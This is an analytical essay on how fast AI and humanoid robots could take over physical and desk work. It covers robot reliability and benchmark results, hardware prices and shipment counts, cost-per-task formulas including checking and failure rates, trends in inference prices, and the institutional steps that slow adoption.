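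Repetition wears out the machine too. Wires break after bending many times, so Reflex, a robot maker in Brooklyn, wants those in its robots to survive at least 20 million bends, which would allow about 28 bends a minute over 12,000 working hours. Motors also overheat. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can now work for five to 15 minutes before it has to stop for ten, according to an industry analyst cited by Understanding AI, so it is idle for between 40% and two thirds of the time. Another manufacturer, Agility Robotics, found that a few of its robots had started to fall over whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing slightly with each step until, after thousands of steps, crouching disconnected a cable. More simulated practice would not have revealed that fault, and better reasoning would not have prevented it.

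### What general-purpose robots could do in 2026

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 tasks that he thought would push the state of the art, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. The start-up Physical Intelligence demonstrated ten of them within three and a half months, much sooner than he expected. But its robot succeeded only 52% of the time, and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. It also needed training for each one, including 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data, to learn to turn a sock inside out. Holson released a harder list in January 2026 (make a bed, hammer a nail, catch an egg), and more than seven months later Understanding AI knew of nobody who had announced a solution to any of the new tasks.

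A company chooses which of its attempts to show, so independent tests are better evidence. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on real two-armed robots in July. They used three makes of arm with six tasks each, including making bread, putting something in a safe and inserting tubes. Each model had ten attempts at each task. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 12.8% of its 180 trials, the second best succeeded in 7.2%, and the worst failed every time. Skilled people steering the same robots by remote control succeeded in every trial.

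*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) measured how fast a single robot arm could move spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, a job much closer to paid work. The best of four publicly available models took about seven times as long per item as a person controlling the same arm. The figure includes failures as well as slowness, because an item the robot dropped out of reach counted as taking the full four minutes allowed. The gap would be larger against a person working with bare hands, who would be faster than one using a robotic gripper.

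Results in real workplaces are better because employers pick jobs that suit the robot. In May 2026 a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse. The robot took around 40 seconds per box. Galbot says that newer installations are twice as fast and that training the robot on a new product takes five minutes. Almost every humanoid at work today has a job like this one, which is too varied for conventional automation but not for the AI.

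These tests probably understate what the best private systems can do. None of the ten models in the RoboDojo trials came from Generalist or Skild AI, two start-ups that announced in August 2026 that their latest models could learn a new task from a single human demonstration. Nobody outside those companies has published success rates for these models on a common set of tasks. If the claim holds up, it matters more than any single score, because the cost of retraining a robot for each job is a large part of why robots do only a few jobs. Newman's test of doing the laundry in a house the robot has never seen remains well beyond anything independent testers have measured.

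### Prices and shipments

Humanoid robot hardware has become much cheaper. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $82,600) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times article. Some of that fall could come from selling more small models, so it may overstate how much cheaper any one robot became. Righetti's lab paid around $1 million for a humanoid in the mid-2000s, and an equivalent from a big Chinese manufacturer now costs about $50,000.

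Humanoid shipments have also grown quickly, although counts differ. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. TechNode (2026), a site that covers Chinese technology, reported about 19,100. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026). IDC (2026) had published its forecast for 2030 in April, before the half-year ended.

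| Who counted | First half of 2026 | Whole of 2026 (forecast) | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 | None given |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | None given | Over 510,000 |
| TechNode | About 19,100 | 60,000 | 500,000 |

Counterpoint's forecast for the year looks safe. It counted another 16,000 humanoid robot shipments in the third quarter, bringing the total by the end of September to over 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Manufacturers' own forecasts deserve more suspicion. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, expected in July to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Counterpoint's figures imply that AgiBot had shipped about 14,000 humanoids by the end of September.

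Few of these robots do a job that a worker used to do. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of shipments in the first half of the year went to entertainment, data collection or research. About 19% went to service and guiding, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, so factories and warehouses received fewer than 4,100 robots. TechNode, however, reported that industrial and commercial uses accounted for more than 70%.

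The labels may explain the contradiction. The Economist estimated that up to 70% of the humanoids made in China in that half-year, around 13,000 machines, went to training centres. That implies total Chinese output of about 18,600, which almost exactly matches TechNode's figures for Chinese manufacturers. The two 70% figures could therefore describe many of the same robots, with one count classing training centres as industrial customers and the other as research. Counterpoint's categories are more useful to a forecaster, because a robot that pours coffee to produce training data helps develop future robots but hasn't replaced a barista.

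Robot use broadened in the second half of the year. IT之家 reports that most of the growth in the third quarter came from robots that serve or guide the public in theme parks, shops and reception areas, while factory and warehouse projects were still trying to prove that the idea works. Counterpoint expects factory and warehouse projects to grow more visibly in the first half of 2027. AgiBot says that its first factory workstation took about four months to go live and that later copies took one to two weeks. If other factories can repeat that, installation will no longer seriously delay nearly identical jobs, though each new kind of job may still take about four months.

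### What an hour of robot work costs

Falling hardware prices alone don't determine whether a robot is cheaper than a worker. Suppose a hypothetical robot costs $50,000, needs $30,000 of upkeep and lasts 12,000 working hours, or about six years of full-time shifts. Its total cost would be $80,000, or $6.67 per working hour.

A robot working at half human speed takes two hours to do what a person does in one, so a human-equivalent hour costs $13.33. If every four robots also need one operator paid $20 an hour, each robot-hour costs another $5. The total is then $11.67 per robot-hour, or $23.33 per human-equivalent hour, which is more than the operator earns.

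| Illustrative case | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
| Human speed, no operator | $6.67 |
| Half human speed, no operator | $13.33 |
| Half human speed, one operator for four robots | $23.33 |
| One seventh of human speed, no operator | $46.67 |
| One seventh of human speed, one operator for four robots | $81.67 |

The last two rows use the speed of the best model in Arkhangelskiy's bin-picking test. He warns that his measure doesn't translate directly into factory output, because a factory also loses time to resets and rescues. The true cost could therefore be even higher.

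Speed and supervision matter much more than the price of the robot. Even if the robot were free, upkeep and the operator would cost $15 an hour in the half-speed case. To undercut a $20-an-hour worker, a robot that shares an operator has to reach 58% of human speed, while a robot without an operator needs only a third of human speed. Employers can also make supervision cheaper by moving it abroad. Some companies already pay workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles. Paying the operator $4 an hour would bring the half-speed case down to $15.33.

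The example leaves out the cost of running the model, breakages and the time hot motors need to cool. It is also optimistic about deployment costs. Historically, the sticker price has been well under half of what it costs to deploy a robot, according to Understanding AI, because somebody has to install it, adapt the workplace and fix what goes wrong. In the example, the sticker price is 62.5% of the total. If it were exactly half, the total would be $100,000 and the supervised half-speed case would cost $26.67 an hour.

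### How long ten million robots would take

Even if robots become affordable, factories still have to build them. Counterpoint forecasts 50,000 robots for 2026. If output doubles every year from that level and no robot wears out, factories will make 100,000 in 2027 and 3.2 million in 2032, bringing the world total to 6.35 million. The total will pass ten million during 2033. If output instead quadruples every year, the total will be 4.25 million at the end of 2029, and factories will make another 12.8 million in 2030.

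| Total built since the start of 2026 | Output doubles every year | Output quadruples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2033 | 2030 |
| 100 million | 2036 | 2032 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2033 |

Wear slows a fast-growing fleet's expansion only slightly, because most of the robots are new. If every robot lasted only two years, the doubling fleet would reach ten million in 2034 instead of 2033.

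Counterpoint's figures put robot output in 2026 at about three times that of 2025, which gives some support to both annual doubling and annual quadrupling. But professional forecasts for 2030 are lower than either rate implies. From Counterpoint's 2026 figure, doubling would give 800,000 robots a year in 2030, and quadrupling would give 25 times IDC's forecast of 510,000. IDC's forecast implies growth of about 79% a year, and at that pace cumulative output would reach ten million in 2034.

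Growth on this scale also needs buyers. Around four-fifths of China's training centres have state backing, and a commercial market for humanoids is unlikely to emerge this decade, according to The Economist. Fortune (2026) reported in June that many Chinese orders in 2025 came from state-owned firms, and described humanoids as fragile and expensive to produce. Governments can sustain production for a few years, but they are unlikely to buy ten million robots that don't work.

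Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects enough demand to arise on its own. He argues that robots will proliferate once AI can do human cognitive work, and he calculates from data on American industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. This rate applies only after full automation, so it can't support a forecast of yearly doubling from 2026. It does suggest that output could keep doubling long after growth in an ordinary industry would have slowed. Whether AI that can do human cognitive work is enough for robots to proliferate depends on whether robots are limited by their intelligence or by their hardware.

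### Whether brains or bodies are the limit

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how much the bodies of humanoid robots hold them back. Cotra, who proposed the self-sufficient AI population as a milestone, thinks humanoids are not very useful mainly because they have bad brains. Lee, who writes for Understanding AI and has followed self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks the bodies are also far from good enough.

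Forecasts depend heavily on whether software or hardware is what limits robots. If software is the limit, a better model could run on existing robots, and capable robots could follow within a few years of AI surpassing people at cognitive work. If hardware is the limit, even a superintelligent model could not do this work until engineers had designed better robot hands and factories had made them, although it could help with both.

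The remote-control tests favour Cotra. In the RoboDojo trials, the same robots succeeded 12.8% of the time under AI control and 100% of the time under human control. But the human operators had also helped to collect the benchmark's data, so they already knew that these arms could do the tasks. The trials therefore show that current models use their robot bodies badly, but not how much work those bodies are unable to do. In the simulated version of the benchmark, experts steering a virtual robot succeeded only 76% of the time overall and 64% on precise tasks. Some of those failures must come from the simulator and the controls rather than from a lack of intelligence.

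One of Lee's two objections concerns hands, which need touch sensors and very fine control of force to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who interviewed him, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack even the sensors to record what human fingers feel. She also gave the usual reply, that robots may get by with different senses, as driverless cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Lee weakens his objection considerably by granting that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world a little, for example by fitting machines with bigger knobs.

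His other objection, about energy use, reliability and repair, is much stronger. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body works for decades and heals its own cuts. A short remote-control test can't detect this problem, because the robot only has to last for the length of the trial. The overheating motors and the flexing circuit board support Lee's objection. So does the experience of Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots were already delivering lunches on a university campus when he visited six years earlier. The robots needed no breakthrough and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they are still far from doing so.

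Cotra asked whether extrapolation would be justified once everyone agreed that the robots' bodies were good enough and production was doubling each year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs follow a predictable curve after scaling begins, but said that nobody can predict when repairs will become cheap enough. He expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. If production doubled each year from 50,000, total output would reach 100 million in ten years and a billion in 14, so his range is close to what simple extrapolation gives. They disagree mostly about whether today's humanoids count as the start of the curve.

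Lee and Cotra also disagree about which robots to watch. Lee expects specialised machines bolted to the floor to do 95% to 99% of a job while a person does the rest, such as carrying parts to the machine, because that is cheaper than a walking humanoid. Employers would get most of the savings, and people would still be needed almost everywhere. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take on the harder tasks at about the same time, much as language models gained coding, conversation and essay writing from one kind of training.

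Cotra accordingly thinks AI that can maintain itself without people is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and puts his median at 50. Based on evidence from 2026, Cotra is probably right that software is what limits robots today, since models fail at tasks that the same arms can do under human control. Lee is probably right that hardware will be the next limit, because a robot that overheats after 15 minutes would still do so if a model could control it as well as a person does.

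### Human hands under AI direction

AI may not need robots to affect physical work. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI systems could direct human workers until robots can do the work. For example, a novice wearing a head camera and an earpiece could repair a boiler if an AI system watched her and told her which valve to close.

Despite his doubts about robots, Lee agrees that this could come a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra asked whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough to do the physical work that an AI population could not. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because the jobs that need a person are scattered, from working at a mine in Chile to climbing telephone poles.

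Much of the equipment that an AI system would need to instruct workers already exists. Firms that collect training data for robots pay cleaners and shop workers to wear cameras and sensors on the job. Sending instructions back to these workers would be a small technical step if the AI system understood what it saw well enough to give good advice at the right moment.

How much this would raise output depends on how much of a worker's productivity comes from knowledge. Good advice could bring a new electrician closer to an experienced one, but it would help someone who carries bricks much less, because they already know what to do and are limited by strength and time. David Manheim, whose objection a LessWrong reader passed on, says Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the gain assumes that worker quality follows a normal distribution, with few people far above average. If the best workers are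 many times better than the average, raising everyone towards their level would increase output far more than estimated. This objection holds only if skill explains the difference. If a plumber earns ten times the average because he has better customers, for example, teaching other plumbers what he knows would not raise their earnings to his level.

Directed workers must also be paid a full wage, so this route can make physical work more productive without making it nearly free. It matters most where experts are scarce but other workers are plentiful. For example, a company that wanted to build chip factories quickly could use it to spread the knowledge of a few specialists across many new technicians, without waiting for better robot hands.

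## What it costs to run a system that can do the work

A technician who takes directions from an AI system still earns a full wage. When software does desk work by itself, the employer pays no wage for that work but pays for every attempt at a task, including the ones that fail. Someone also has to spend time finding out which attempts failed.

### The cost of a finished task

Three quantities determine what an employer pays for one good result:

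cost of a finished task = (cost of one run + cost of checking it) ÷ chance of success

If one run in five succeeds, the employer needs five runs on average to get a success. Somebody has to check each run, because nobody knows in advance which one will succeed.

Suppose a task takes a person four hours at $50 an hour, so it costs $200. An AI run costs $30, checking it costs $25, and half the runs succeed. The employer needs two attempts on average at $55 each, or $110, which is a little over half what the person costs. If only one run in five succeeds, the AI costs $275 on average, and the person is cheaper.

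If inference were ten times cheaper, a run would cost $3. If one run in five succeeded, each finished task would cost $140, including $125 for checking.

| Chance of success | Run costs $30 | Run costs $3 | Run is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | $110 | $56 | $50 |
| One in five | $275 | $140 | $125 |
| One in ten | $550 | $280 | $250 |

Raising the success rate from one in five to one in two saves $165 per task, more than the $135 saved by the tenfold price cut. At one success in ten, no price cut makes the system cheaper than a person, because checking its work alone costs more than the person does. For robots, too, speed and supervision mattered more than the price of the machine.

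The formula assumes that the employer can keep trying until a run succeeds. An employer who tries the AI once and gives the failures to a person pays an average of $55 plus half of $200, or $155, if half of the attempts succeed. Either way, the AI is worth using only if its chance of success is above 27.5% ($55 divided by $200).

The formula also assumes that the checker catches every failure. Suppose it misses one bad result in ten, and each one it misses costs $1,000 to fix later. If half the runs succeed, one accepted result in eleven is bad, and the average cost rises to about $191, almost the same as the person's. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison would add the cost of their mistakes to the $200.

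Checking costs vary greatly between kinds of work. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a test on unsolved mathematics problems, required every proof to be in Lean, a formal language that a computer can verify, so checking cost almost nothing. The paper contrasts this with the First Proof project, which accepted proofs in ordinary prose and needed 30 expert referees to review 39 submissions, with two or three referees for each. Checking most office work is more like refereeing the prose proofs.

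A cheaper run can also make the finished task more expensive. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) varied the instructions and the amount of thinking that AI agents did on five coding tasks. Given only the raw report of a fault in Astropy, a software library for astronomers, the agents fixed it 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. If a low-effort run cost $1 and each check cost $25, a fix would cost about $55 on average, counting failed attempts. A high-effort run could cost almost $30 and still produce a cheaper fix. Agents that received a structured description of the fault succeeded 99.6% of the time. On three of the other four tasks, the agents nearly always succeeded at every setting, so extra thinking only added cost.

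### Why long tasks cost more than their length suggests

Software agents, like robots, fail more often on long tasks. Toby Ord has modelled this with a half-life, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Each further half-life of task length halves the chance of success. An agent with a half-life of two hours completes a four-hour task 25% of the time and an eight-hour task about 6% of the time. Moving from four hours to eight doubles the price of a run and cuts the success rate to a quarter, so each success costs eight times as much. The cost of having a person do the task only doubles.

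*Agent economics a BOTEC on feasibility*, a back-of-the-envelope calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum, combined Ord's model with real inference prices. It concluded that price cuts "cannot meaningfully shift" the task length at which agents stop being worth their cost, and that reliability is almost the only thing that matters. Its author published a revised version after Ord commented on it.

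The conclusion is too strong while agents are still fairly expensive. If we ignore the cost of checking, an agent with a two-hour half-life that costs a tenth as much per hour as a person breaks even on tasks of about 6.6 hours. At a hundredth of the person's price, it breaks even at about 13 hours, so a tenfold price cut doubles the break-even length. The next tenfold cut adds another 6.6 hours, an increase of only half. By contrast, each doubling of the half-life doubles the break-even length.

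The calculation also assumes that a mistake wastes all the work on a long task. If somebody can check the work every hour, a mistake wastes only an hour, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the task's length. Software often allows this because programmers can test each part separately. An employer who can't tell whether a legal strategy was sound until the case ends can't limit the loss this way.

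### How fast the price of a given ability falls

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, measured how quickly the token price of matching leading models' past scores on six benchmarks fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but the fastest falls were all recent and may not last.

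Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of working before they reply, so the price of a token is a poor guide to the price of an answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared the cost of running whole benchmarks, and found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Over the same period, the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

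These two trends are compatible, because existing abilities get cheaper while new ones cost more at first than earlier ones did when they were new. A forecast of when AI will first manage a task therefore gives a date when using AI for that task will still be expensive.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, gives the fastest recent estimate, a 13-fold fall each year since 2023 in the price of a given level of AI performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) explains that the method is to find the cheapest way of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It compares the fall to a $50,000 car costing $296 two years later. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), highlights the report's most striking example.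 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, for about $0.30 a question in January 2025. GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 in mid-2026, a fall of roughly 80-fold a year, far above the report's average.

Prices don't fall evenly. According to TGRT Haber's *Tarihin en hızlı ucuzlayan teknolojisi yapay zeka oldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, the cost of some tasks hardly moved for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The average fall also slowed from 66% a quarter at the start to 32% two years later. Those rates compound to annual falls of about 75-fold and less than fivefold, so a forecaster who extends the early rate will be far too optimistic.

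Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute gets a much lower figure in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses 21,024 list prices to estimate how the price of a token changed for a model of constant ability. The price fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7, from January 2025 to July 2026. Other ways of handling errors in the benchmark scores gave falls of 29% to 59%. Half of the total change came in two months when developers released cheap new models, and prices at constant ability did not fall between January and July 2026.

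Most of the disagreement comes from what each researcher measured. Roodman tracked the price of the cheapest model that could do a particular task, while Zhu tracked prices across all the models on sale. An employer with a fixed task can switch to the cheapest adequate model, so Roodman's measure is a better guide to when a known task becomes affordable. It is less useful for firms that always buy the newest model. Zhu found that the average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, and that quality-adjusted prices fell only because buyers got better models for similar money.

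Neither figure establishes the price of finished work. Roodman's five benchmarks contain no jobs, and developers have good reason to train small, cheap models to do well on well-known exams. Zhu estimated a price per completed task, but his data can't show whether that price rose or fell. He had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. He also had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models that define Epoch's cost frontier, so he says his series cannot test Epoch's 13-fold figure.

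Some causes of the fall in price can last longer than others. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score by a factor of 3.2 a year (margin of error 1.5 to 6.8). Chips give about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Together, these cut the price by a factor of nearly five a year. Faster estimates also include effects such as price competition and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run. Competition can cut a developer's profit margin to zero only once, so the slower rate is safer for forecasts of more than a few years.

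In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use a similar rate, assuming that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They add that more advanced systems may need far more computing power, and that much useful work may require those systems. In cyber-defence, for example, cheaper AI also helps attackers, so defenders may have to keep buying the most advanced systems.

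### From possible to affordable

If a system can do a task but costs too much, the wait until it is affordable depends on the size of the gap and the speed of the price fall:

years to wait = log(cost gap) ÷ log(yearly price fall)

If an AI costs 100 times as much as a person for the same work and its cost falls tenfold each year, it will match the person's cost in two years (2 ÷ 1, using base-10 logarithms). If its cost falls fivefold each year, it will take nearly three years (2 ÷ 0.7).

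| Yearly fall in price | Source of the rate | Tenfold gap | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 times | Roodman | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | Gundlach and colleagues, upper figure | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 times | Gundlach and colleagues, lower figure | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 4 times | Genewein and colleagues | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
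| 1.7 times | Zhu | 4.5 years | 9.0 years | 13.5 years |

The time needed to close the gap grows with the logarithm of its size, so a large error in the gap matters less than an error in the rate. Mistaking a thousandfold gap for a hundredfold one puts the forecast off by a year at the tenfold rate. For a hundredfold gap, using Roodman's rate when Zhu's is right puts it off by more than seven years.

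The calculation applies only to the part of the cost that is falling. In the example with one success in five, the AI costs $275 and the person costs $200, so the price of inference has to fall only by half, to $15 a run, to close the gap. With one success in ten, cheaper inference alone would never close the gap. Checking would also have to get cheaper, or the system more reliable.

### What agents cost against a software engineer

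The clearest comparison with wages comes from the group METR, which measures AI agents by the length of software task they can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a 2025 METR chart to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. If a task takes an engineer two hours, for example, he divided the agent's bill by two. The engineers cost $120 an hour.

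Each agent has a point where its hourly cost is lowest, beyond which extra spending adds less and less ability. This minimum ranged from $0.40 for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of what the agents could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage. Since the agents failed half the time, an employer would pay double these amounts for successful work, not counting the cost of checking it.

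Ord concludes that METR's trend may be moving further from what is economical, and that use in real workplaces will lag increasingly behind it. He calls the evidence moderate. The chart covers only a few models, and METR's estimates of the prices of OpenAI's models may have been several times too high.

Even if the prices were right, they would imply only a short delay. At $700 per successful hour, o3 cost nearly six times as much as an engineer. That gap would close in about eight months at Roodman's rate of price decline, or in a little over a year if prices fell fivefold annually. The delay would grow to several years only if each new generation of agents started with a much larger gap than the last. Ord suspects this is happening, but his chart has too little data to show it.

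He has made a related argument about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. He thinks it improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, which developers have to pay for every time anyone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the cost of reaching a given ability falls fast and that the data on this kind of training are limited. The reply is convincing for tasks that AI can already do, but falling costs don't help an employer who needs the newest ability this year.

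Forecasts made before these price falls could easily be too pessimistic about cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 16% chance that inference would fall below $25 per human-equivalent hour by 2043, even assuming the algorithms existed. Several agents on Ord's chart already cost less than that in 2025, though only for short software tasks.

### Results that depend on the budget

How well a system does on a hard problem depends partly on how much somebody is willing to spend. Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom fixed the budget in advance when they tested five models on open mathematical problems. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra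 settled two, and the other four settled none. At that success rate a solution costs roughly $10,000, which the researchers call modest for an important open problem. It is about five weeks' pay for a mathematician on $100,000 a year.

A pricing mistake showed how much the $300 limit matters. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the testers metered its spending at another model's rates, which were about half the real ones. Most attempts therefore cost about $550. In the same run, Astra disproved a conjecture dating from 1931 for $405. The official score excludes that result because it exceeded the limit, so it counts two solutions instead of three.

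Further attempts with larger budgets brought the total to five conjectures, for more than $220,000. That is about $44,000 per conjecture, although some of the money went on settling the same ones again. The attempts also show when it makes sense to try again after a failure. Astra settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It settled two more in one attempt out of three. It failed in all 172 completed attempts on 56 others.

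About 7% of all attempts succeeded. If every conjecture had the same 7% chance, the probability of six successes in six attempts on a given one would be about one in seven million. The conjectures clearly differ in difficulty, and for most of them the chance at these budgets may be close to zero. Dividing the cost of a run by the average success rate gives the right price for solving some conjecture on the list, but a badly wrong price for solving a particular one. An employer has the same problem if an agent succeeds half the time because it can easily do half the tasks and can't do the rest. Retrying failed tasks would then waste money, and the employer would do better to give them to a person.

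*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, listed 17 solved problems as of 29 October 2026. That count includes solutions by anybody at any cost, many of them from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month, so it can't be compared with Astra's two, which came from single attempts on a fixed budget. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that such announcements often leave out the number of attempts and the computing cost.

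### How many copies the chips allow

A system that costs less than a worker can still be scarce, because the available computing power limits how many copies can run at once. *Counting AGIs* estimates the size of a first AGI population by dividing the available computing power by the amount each copy needs. If each AGI were as productive as a typical American worker, a few thousand would have almost no effect, while a hundred million would come close to doubling the American workforce, which had 135 million full-time workers in 2024.

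In May 2026 the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If each copy of an AI system needs one H100 and works at human speed all week, it works 168 hours to a person's 40, so 20 million copies do the work of 84 million people. If each copy needs ten H100s, there are only 2 million copies, and they do the work of 8.4 million people. Both figures assume that all the chips are used for this work, although developers also need chips to train new models and run experiments.

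Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated that the company could run about 7 million digital workers when GPT-5 was its leading model. The article puts the cost at $1 to $10 per task, low enough to give employers a strong incentive to use AI wherever it works. But the world's working population is around a hundred times larger or more, so 7 million digital workers could not cause explosive growth even if they could replace people completely. The limit in this case was chips rather than price, since employers might have wanted far more of these workers than the chips could run.

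*Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, reports that the computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6 times in a year and their capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times. Starting from 7 million workers, growth would pass the 135 million full-time workers in America in about three years at the first rate and about two at the second. In October 2026 Epoch AI argued that the chips under construction could support more AI agents than America has workers. Better algorithms also raise the number of copies that can run on the same chips, which triples if each copy needs a third of the computing power. A more capable system that needs ten times as much computing power per copy would cut the number to a tenth.

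A chip shortage could also raise the price. In the example with a 50% success rate, an employer gains from using the AI as long as a run costs less than $75, since ($75 + $25) ÷ 0.5 is $200. If there were too few chips to serve everyone, a run that costs the developer $30 could therefore sell for up to $75. Employers could still afford the system at that price, but they would save almost nothing by using it. Forecasts based on the developer's costs would show the gap closing earlier than employers would notice.

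### Which tasks are worth automating

Studies of AI "exposure" estimate which tasks AI could do. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg et al., 2024) examines which of these tasks would be cost-effective to automate with computer vision, the analysis of images by AI. It finds that only 23% of the wages American firms pay for vision tasks go to tasks that would be worth automating. In one example, a small bakery employs five bakers on $48,000 each, and about 6% of their work is checking whether ingredients have gone off. A camera system that did this checking could save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

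The bakery has to recover a fixed cost from the wages of only five workers. Svanberg and colleagues expected automation to spread faster if a supplier sold the same system to many firms. General language models have largely done this for desk work, because one developer pays for the training and millions of customers share the cost. A law firm of five people can use the same model as a firm of 5,000 without building anything. Small firms still have to connect the model to their files and learn how to use it, but the fixed cost no longer rules out automating most small tasks.

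For desk work, the cost of failure therefore now matters more than the cost of development. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that it had tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that led its general index of AI ability, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch's staff do research and writing, so the models might have done better on clerical work.

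A model that fails that standard can still save money if an employee finishes its work. In the earlier example, suppose running the model and checking its output costs $55, and the draft cuts the person's time from four hours to two. The task then costs $155 instead of $200, but the employer still needs the person.

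## The time from a working system to wide use

Before an employee can work from an AI system's drafts, someone at the firm has to buy access to the model, connect it to the firm's files, decide who checks the output and accept responsibility for mistakes. AI comes into wide use as millions of firms make these decisions, which depend only partly on how capable the model is.

### The steps between a model and routine work

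Imagine an insurer that wants an AI system to settle claims for damaged cars. The table lists what has to happen before it can.

| Step | What has to happen | What better AI could shorten | What it could not shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The developer puts the model on sale | Some of the safety testing | A decision to withhold the model |
| Integration | Engineers connect it to claims files, photographs and payments | Writing and testing the connecting software | Getting permission from whoever controls the data |
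| Redesign of work | Managers change who approves payments and what staff do | Drafting a new process | Getting managers and staff to agree to it |
| Liability and regulation | The firm settles who pays for wrong decisions | The number of mistakes, and the paperwork | Court cases and new laws |
| Trust | The firm runs the system beside its staff until the results convince it | Checking each result | Waiting for enough real cases |
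| Replacement of equipment | The firm retires its old computer system | Moving the records | Waiting until the old system is worth scrapping |

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, gives similar reasons why the adoption of AI may lag behind its abilities: institutional and organisational friction, the work of integrating systems, and cost. Neil Thompson, who studies automation at MIT, calls the final stretch to wide use a "last mile" problem, according to Krass in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce*.

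Even a reliable system takes time to earn trust. If the insurer finds no errors in 3,000 claims, it can be about 95% confident that the system errs less than once in 1,000 claims. Checking that many takes 60 working days at 50 claims a day. An error that could bankrupt the firm has to be much rarer, and showing with the same confidence that it happens less than once in a million claims would take three million claims without one. A more capable system would have to pass just as many checks. Insurers could pool their results because they would all be running copies of the same model, whereas each new employee has to earn trust separately. However, at least some of the checks would have to be repeated for each new version of the model.

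In health care, good exam results have proved a poor substitute for a hospital's own trials. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. A hospital that insists on its own trial therefore has a reason for the delay.

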